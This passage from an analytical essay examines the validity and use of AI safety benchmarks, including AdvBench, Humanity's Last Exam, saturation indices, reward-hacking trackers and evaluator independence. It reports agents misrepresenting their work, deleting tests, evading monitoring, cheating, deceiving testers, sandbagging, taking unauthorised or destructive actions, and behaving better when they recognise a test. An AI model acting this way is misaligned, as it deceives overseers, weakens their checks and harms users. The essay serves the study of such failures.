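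XSTest, which measures over-refusal, succeeded as a supplement to tests of harmful requests, and researchers still need those tests. Three of the nine suites that Röttger and colleagues examined included XSTest, and *How Few-shot Demonstrations* lists it as an established benchmark alongside AdvBench and HarmBench.

### TruthfulQA and the stereotype tests

Use of TruthfulQA, a benchmark from 2022, may have declined after criticism. It appeared most often in the 2024 count of safety datasets in model releases. That same year, Ren and colleagues linked its scores to general ability. None of the 11 later releases that Desai and colleagues checked included it.

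The criticism may not have caused this change. HarmBench and XSTest were missing too, and the two reviews covered different sets of developers. Developers that treated TruthfulQA as a test of ability may also have replaced it with harder tests. Researchers still use TruthfulQA, including in a 2026 paper on steering models' behaviour.

CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two tests of stereotyping from 2020, check whether a language model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to an altered version. In 2021, an audit by Blodgett and colleagues found many faulty comparisons, including some that did not express a meaningful stereotype. Even after the audit, other researchers adapted CrowS-Pairs to French.

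Neither test was among the six datasets that appeared in at least three of the nine suites, or among the five that developers reported most often in 2024. BBQ, a newer bias test, was in both groups. This is consistent with the audit having pushed people towards BBQ, but we would need counts of use from before 2021 to show that use of the older tests declined.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) tests academic knowledge rather than safety, but the dates of its criticism and later use are unusually clear. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released it in early 2025. It has 2,500 questions, and its makers offered $500,000 in prizes to attract good ones.

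The makers of Humanity's Last Exam wanted questions that the best models of the time could not answer. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and that about 13,000 questions the models failed went to human reviewers. The makers did not expect reviewers to check every solution in full, and *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* (The Decoder) reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

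This kind of filter can concentrate errors. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong official answer. If models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, the filter removes 760 and leaves 190. It also leaves all 50 faulty questions if no model gives the wrong official answer. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%, and human reviewers then have to find them.

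In July 2025, FutureHouse, which develops AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that the audit covered 321 questions. The literature supported about half of the answers, and the remaining fifth depended on interpretation.

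Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the exam's mentions in 2025 release announcements came after the audit. They conclude that criticism of a benchmark's quality has little effect on its popularity with developers. The exam had been public for about six months before the audit, and about five months of the year remained, so its use seems to have grown. More model releases in the autumn could produce the same pattern.

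Developers also had some reason to keep using it. About 93 questions, just under 4% of the exam, had contradicted answers, and the audit did not show how many errors there were in other subjects.

The exam's makers disputed the size of the problem. In their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to reject an answer. The makers estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public exam, and argued that some questions draw on laboratory experience that outsiders can't easily check in the literature. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would update with corrections and new questions.

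A broader check found more faults. In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, sorted all 2,500 questions with the help of experts and AI models:

| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound as published | 668 | 27% |
| Repaired | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 73% includes questions with ambiguous wording or faulty notation, as well as doubtful cases that the team put in the uncertain group, so it is not the share of official answers that were wrong. But eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes models that compete on the exam.

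Developers continued to publish scores on the exam after the audit. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* links to developers' results for models released as late as July 2026, a year later. The criticism led to repairs, and FutureHouse released a smaller set of checked questions, but developers kept using the exam's name and promoting their models with its scores.

### Age, citations and saturation

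A benchmark without any errors can still lose its value through saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured it in 60 text benchmarks that were in active use. They compared the best model's score with the fifth-best model's:

R = (best score - fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(-R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the expected random error, and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The team counted a benchmark as highly saturated if its index was at least 0.7. They used the square root of the number of questions when calculating the error, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results.

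Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%. For a test with 400 questions, the calculation uses a sample size of 20, which gives a standard error of about 10 points and an index of 0.86. For a test with 10,000 questions, it uses a sample size of 100, and the same scores give an index of 0.47. The team's finding that larger benchmarks are less saturated is therefore partly a result of the formula.

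Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 with a saturation index of at least 0.9. Since the team chose benchmarks in active use, people evidently keep running many tests that no longer distinguish between the best models. But the index also counts a test as saturated if the top five models all score about 30%, even though better models could later outscore them.

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those up to two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of questions were the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the team analysed many factors together.

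Benchmarks with more citations were also more saturated, but they had been around for longer. After Akhtar and colleagues adjusted for age, the remaining links with popularity were weak:

| Measure of adoption | Correlation with saturation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Total citations | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Growth in citations | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Appearances in developers' reports | 0.05 | 0.73 |

The study can't rule out a modest effect of popularity. A sample of 60 could easily be too small to detect one. The team also drew most of its benchmarks from developers' reports and highly cited papers, so the study mostly compares popular benchmarks with each other and can't show how they differ from ones that almost nobody uses.

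### More users, more known flaws

Popular benchmarks can look less valid than obscure ones because more people check them for faults. Suppose two benchmarks each have 500 questions, 50 of them faulty. Auditors check 400 questions in the popular one and find 40 faults, while one user checks 50 questions in the obscure one and finds five. The popular benchmark would then have eight times as many known faults, even though both have the same 10% error rate.

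This scrutiny bias may affect the data from Akhtar and colleagues, who found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks. Those 40 averaged 51.5 months old, compared with 30.9 months for the others. Older benchmarks may be worse because methods have improved, or critics may have had more time to examine them. To tell these explanations apart, auditors would need to apply the same checks to random samples of questions from popular and obscure benchmarks.

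The same bias affects the histories in this section. AdvBench and Humanity's Last Exam have detailed records of criticism because so many people use them. If the few users of an obscure test abandoned it after finding an error, there would probably be no such record, so famous cases may make criticism look less effective than it is.

### Training for the test

Heavy use can also make a test less valid, because developers have more reason to improve their scores on it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Baack and colleagues describe a mild form of this problem, in which developers tune a model to a test's known format, and a more serious one, in which they train it on the test questions. Developers can do the second by accident if their training data includes websites that contain the questions.

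Suppose a model refuses 80% of the requests in AdvBench and 80% of unpublished harmful requests. Its developer then trains it on AdvBench, and it now refuses 99% of the AdvBench requests but only 82% of the unpublished ones. AdvBench used to be a good estimate of the model's refusal rate on unpublished requests, but it now overstates that rate by 17 points, even though its requests haven't changed.

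A private set of similar questions can reveal this problem. Humanity's Last Exam kept one for that purpose, and it lists models released after the exam separately because their developers could have seen the public questions. Keeping questions private may not prevent saturation, though. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 they studied were private.

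A rising score alone does not show that a developer has trained for the test, because the model may really have improved. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety and argue that each suspected case of Goodhart's law needs evidence of how the score stopped reflecting the quality it was meant to measure. In the example above, the evidence would be the gap between the scores on old and new requests.

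### Continuity with old results

The best reason to keep using a flawed test is to compare new results with earlier ones. If ten papers measured their attacks on AdvBench, an eleventh can compare its method with all of them by using the same requests. Switching to a better test means running the old methods again, which can be expensive or impossible. *Graph of Attacks*, for instance, reports that the prompts from an earlier method could not be obtained and were too expensive to generate again.

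Some flaws also have little effect on comparisons between models. If a fifth of an exam's official answers are wrong and models never match them, two models whose true scores are 60% and 50% will score 48% and 40%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the order is right. The order can change if the errors are mostly in one subject, because models that are good at that subject lose more points. A model that has memorised the wrong answers would also gain an unfair advantage.

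Keeping a benchmark so that new results can be compared with old ones is less useful if researchers have changed the test but kept its name. A result on all 520 AdvBench requests is not comparable with one on the 50-request selection, and neither is comparable with a result from a different scorer. No number of old scores can support a claim about an aspect of safety that the test can't measure.

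Running the old and new tests together for a while, as the recent papers that pair AdvBench with HarmBench or StrongREJECT do, preserves some continuity. Zhai and colleagues also ran eight models on both versions of Humanity's Last Exam, and their results allow a rough conversion of old scores by adding 7 to 10 points. But that range is too wide to rank models with close scores. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of independent test results, shows Claude Fable 5 ahead of Claude Opus 5 by 55.5% to 54.9%. Finding out which does better on the corrected questions would require running both models again.

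## Do the tests in common use cover the risks that matter?

Public safety benchmarks mostly test short exchanges in English about familiar kinds of harm. They provide much less evidence about other languages, realistic conversations, vulnerable users, and agents that work through long tasks on their own. Developers and governments now rely on other tests for some of their most important decisions, and outsiders can't inspect many of those tests.

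### Languages, conversations and vulnerable users

Röttger and colleagues recorded the languages of the 144 open safety datasets in their census, which ends in December 2024:

| Languages | Datasets |
|---|---|
| English only | 113 |
| English and at least one other | 16 |
| Chinese only | 10 |
| Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean or Swedish only | 5 (one each) |

One dataset covers 106 languages, but its test cases are machine translations from English. The other 143 datasets together cover 31 languages. Machine-translated tests can show whether a model still refuses a request in Bengali, but they can't include the slurs, scams and political disputes that Bengali speakers know and English speakers don't.

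In Solanke's 2026 catalogue, 165 of 195 benchmarks (85%) are in English only. The share was 78% in the earlier census, but the two lists had different rules for inclusion, so the difference isn't evidence of a trend.

Few of the datasets contain natural conversations between people and chatbots. Researchers, mostly the datasets' own authors, wrote 70 of the 144 by hand. Another 26 came from templates. HolisticBias, for example, combines 26 sentence patterns with about 600 descriptions of people to produce 459,800 test cases. Language models wrote all the questions in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023. A researcher who invents a harmful request will usually state it plainly, but a real user may reveal what they want over several messages.

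Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 benchmarks by how well people already understood the risk being tested:

| Kind of risk | What the benchmark does | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Tests a familiar risk with fixed prompts | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Searches for new forms of an expected failure | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Tests a problem that other fields have documented but safety testers usually ignore | 5 |
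| Unknown unknowns | Looks for failures that nobody predicted | 2 |

Harms that fall more heavily on vulnerable groups belong in the third row, which has only five benchmarks, though OpenAI's recent system cards do include tests for users under 18. The first row has 170 partly because a benchmark is a fixed list of questions, which is poorly suited to finding surprises. Only 72 of the review's 210 benchmarks state which risks they leave out, so a buyer could mistake a good score on a narrow test for evidence of general safety. This problem would be easier for benchmark authors to fix.

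### What people report about agents

Yu and colleagues also found that benchmark makers had largely neglected weaknesses in tool use and failures that develop over many steps. These are common subjects of complaint. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. Five of its categories are:

| Complaint | Reports | Share |
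|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 1,566 | 43.4% |
| Destructive actions | 622 | 17.2% |
| Sycophancy | 328 | 9.1% |
| Unauthorised access | 237 | 6.6% |
| Reward hacking (cheating to pass a check) | 217 | 6.0% |

One report can count in several categories. Sycophancy is the only one of these five that Röttger and colleagues list as a subject of their census. Most of the incidents did little or no damage, but the project rated 618 as significant and 121 as severe, meaning that the harm was irreversible or critical.

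Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model classified them. The published ones come from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong, where many users are programmers or AI researchers. They show what technical people complain about, but not how often agents misbehave or what happens to other users.

Records of real work give a better idea of how often agents misbehave. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI, covered 8,600 coding sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent that had to update a set of software tests deleted a test it had failed to convert, then told the user that the tests were converted. A benchmark that only asks questions would miss this, because the false claim matters only because of what the agent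 did earlier.

### The tests behind release decisions

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. These failures concerned the model's main selling point, since people had expected it to improve most at working without human help.

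Neither account gives scores, so readers can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, would have passed the same tests. The cancellation also makes the tests harder to validate. OpenAI can compare test results with real use only for models it releases, so it won't learn how GPT-6.1 Astra would have treated customers.

Governments also run their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute checked five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In August, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic agents had taken unauthorised actions in the institute's tests. One tried to trick a person into running malicious code.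 Some of these actions took place on the open internet, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker). The institute does not sell models, and it can test rival companies' models in the same way.

Developers are also giving more outside assessors access. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise.

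### A new measure of cheating

Some newer tests publish their results but keep their contents private. The security company Gray Swan launched one such collection, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. It gives results from 17 benchmarks, and the company keeps the test items secret so that developers can't train on them. The tracker's benchmark for reward hacking gives agents ordinary jobs in 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which they cheat.

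Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a typical case. An agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The 20 models' scores varied enormously:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
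| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences between scores in this table mean little. With 25 scenarios, a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others would score 0.8%. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

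The jobs resemble real work, which supports the test's ecological validity. But the tracker's front page does not compare the scores with behaviour in real use, and two other studies suggest that a low score may not hold elsewhere.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder ones. Thaman suggests that developers' training suppresses cheating only when the model can solve the task honestly. Simple changes to the environment that removed opportunities to cheat lowered the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models still completed as many tasks. A model's cheating rate therefore depends on the setting in which it is tested.

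Whether an agent cheats also depends on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even if Gray Swan's rates are accurate for agents working alone, they could be far too low for agents working in a team.

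Neither study tested Gray Swan's benchmark directly. Researchers could do so by checking whether it ranks models in the same order as Thaman's benchmark, and then whether models with low scores on it misreport their work less often in coding sessions like those Zhang studied.

It is too early to measure the tracker's adoption, though it has attracted press coverage, including *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Its adoption will also look different from that of AdvBench or BBQ. Because the test items are secret, other people can only quote the scores or ask Gray Swan to do the testing. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to developers and is building 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests.

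### When a model recognises a test

A test score predicts behaviour in real use only if the model behaves similarly in both. A model that can tell when someone is testing it may not. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and normally the rest of the time. Then

misbehaviour in tests = (1 - share of tests recognised) × misbehaviour in real use

Two invented models show what this can do to a ranking:

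| Model | Misbehaviour in real use | Tests recognised | Misbehaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 1.0% |
| B | 2% | 20% | 1.6% |

Model A looks safer, although it misbehaves five times as often with real users. Correcting the scores would require knowing how often each model recognises a test and how much doing so changes its behaviour.

The 2026 evidence leaves it unclear how much GPT-5.2's ability to recognise tests lowers its measured misbehaviour rate. If its real rate were 10% and it always behaved well in tests it recognised, the measured rate would depend on how many it recognised. If it recognised only the tests that Williams and colleagues saw it openly reason about (at most 26.8%), the measured rate would be 7.3%, a fairly small error. If it silently recognised as many as it could identify when asked (at least 98.9%), the measured rate would be about 0.1%. Neither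 extreme is likely, and the study doesn't show where the true figure lies between them.

Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, can recognize tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites Anthropic's March report on Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being evaluated during BrowseComp, a web search test. In October, the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about a July test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The drop in attacks could reflect better training, recognition of the test, or both.

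A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens good results more than bad ones, because a model that misbehaves under that suspicion has still misbehaved. When the institute told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall. This counts against the objection a developer might raise, that the model thought nothing was real.

Training a model for a test can make its score misleading in the same way, even if the model never recognises that it is being tested. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can't easily tell whether such training explains developers' scores on alignment benchmarks.

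### What regulators ask of benchmarks

Several parts of the EU's AI Act give benchmarks a role. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review by researchers at the European Commission, list these:

| Part of the Act | Use of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Article 15(2) | Measuring the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems |
| Article 51(1) and Annex XIII | Deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk |
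| Article 58(2) | Developing tests in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out systems under supervision |

The Act does not name the benchmarks to use. Its code of practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply, gives more detail. Early drafts mentioned benchmarks as one way to assess risk. The final version, from July 2025, calls for evaluations with internal validity (the result is sound within the test), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility. External validity would be the hardest requirement for popular safety benchmarks to meet, since few studies have compared their scores with real use. The code sets no numerical standard for external validity, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether a test is good enough.

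Regulation can also give developers a reason to want low scores. A high capability score helps sell a model, but under Article 51 it may bring extra legal duties. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers can make models deliberately underperform on tests, a practice known as sandbagging. Regulators therefore have reason to compare the results a company submits to them with those it advertises.

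A review of about 110 critiques of benchmarks from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later, concludes that benchmarks deserve as much scrutiny as the models they test. That scrutiny matters more once a score has legal consequences, because a company can't switch to another test if the official one is flawed.

### Private tests and public checks

A developer can keep a private test's questions out of training data, build the test around its own product, and update it quickly. Some tests also need to be secret for safety, because a public benchmark on biological weapons, for example, could help an attacker. These are good reasons to expect private tests to fit current risks better than a list of questions from 2023.

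But outsiders have to trust the result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that public documents rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Hiring an outside tester only partly solves this, because developers can strongly influence what the tester examines, when, and what gets published. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors choose their own measures, protect construct and ecological validity, and have access to confidential information. Of the four levels of assurance in their scheme, the lowest matches the best current practice, and the top two aren't feasible yet.

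Cotra, who works at METR, argues that auditing is premature because companies' safety claims are too vague to verify. She would rather have evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions and judge how good the evaluators are. METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face shows how much evaluators can publish in practice. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code, so readers can assess the reasoning but can't repeat the work.

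The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the science and independence of outside testing, and *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's arrangements will lead to meaningful oversight. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the 12 organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testers, have close ties to the AI industry and to charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on extinction risk.

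Transluce is unusually open about its funding. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. It received nothing from either company and had done no paid evaluations. These figures don't show that Transluce's findings are biased, but readers have little way to rule out bias unless someone with different funding can repeat the work.

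Outsiders can check public benchmarks for errors. Critics could find the duplicates in AdvBench because anyone can download it. A compromise would be to give two unrelated organisations the same private test, then publish its questions once a replacement is ready. Outsiders could then check the old questions for errors while models are tested on new ones.

### Disagreement about which risks matter

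People who disagree about the dangers of AI will also disagree about which gaps in testing are serious. Cotra prioritizes the risk that humanity loses control of AI, and writes that some researchers and industry leaders now consider it urgent enough to slow development. Bak-Coleman dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims". Someone who shares his view might fund tests of a model's safety for Hindi speakers or teenagers before tests of whether it would resist being shut down.

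Measuring a test's validity cannot settle which risks matter. Even a perfectly valid test of social bias would not tell us how much bias matters compared with a small chance of catastrophe. Some organisations try to cover both kinds of risk. Gray Swan divides its nine areas of risk into five general ones, such as bias and data protection, and four catastrophic ones, such as biological weapons and loss of control. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine self-harm and addiction as well as cyberattacks and systems that pursue the wrong goals.

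Tests of ordinary cheating could appeal to both camps, because an agent that deletes another team's files causes a loss today, whatever one thinks about extinction. It is less certain that the results also indicate a risk of catastrophe. The headline of Cawley's article quotes the view that cheating at low stakes points to bigger problems at higher stakes. Faisal cites some support from Anthropic, which found in August that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. That experiment studied the effects of training, not whether the models with the highest scores on Gray Swan's tracker are the most likely to cause a disaster.
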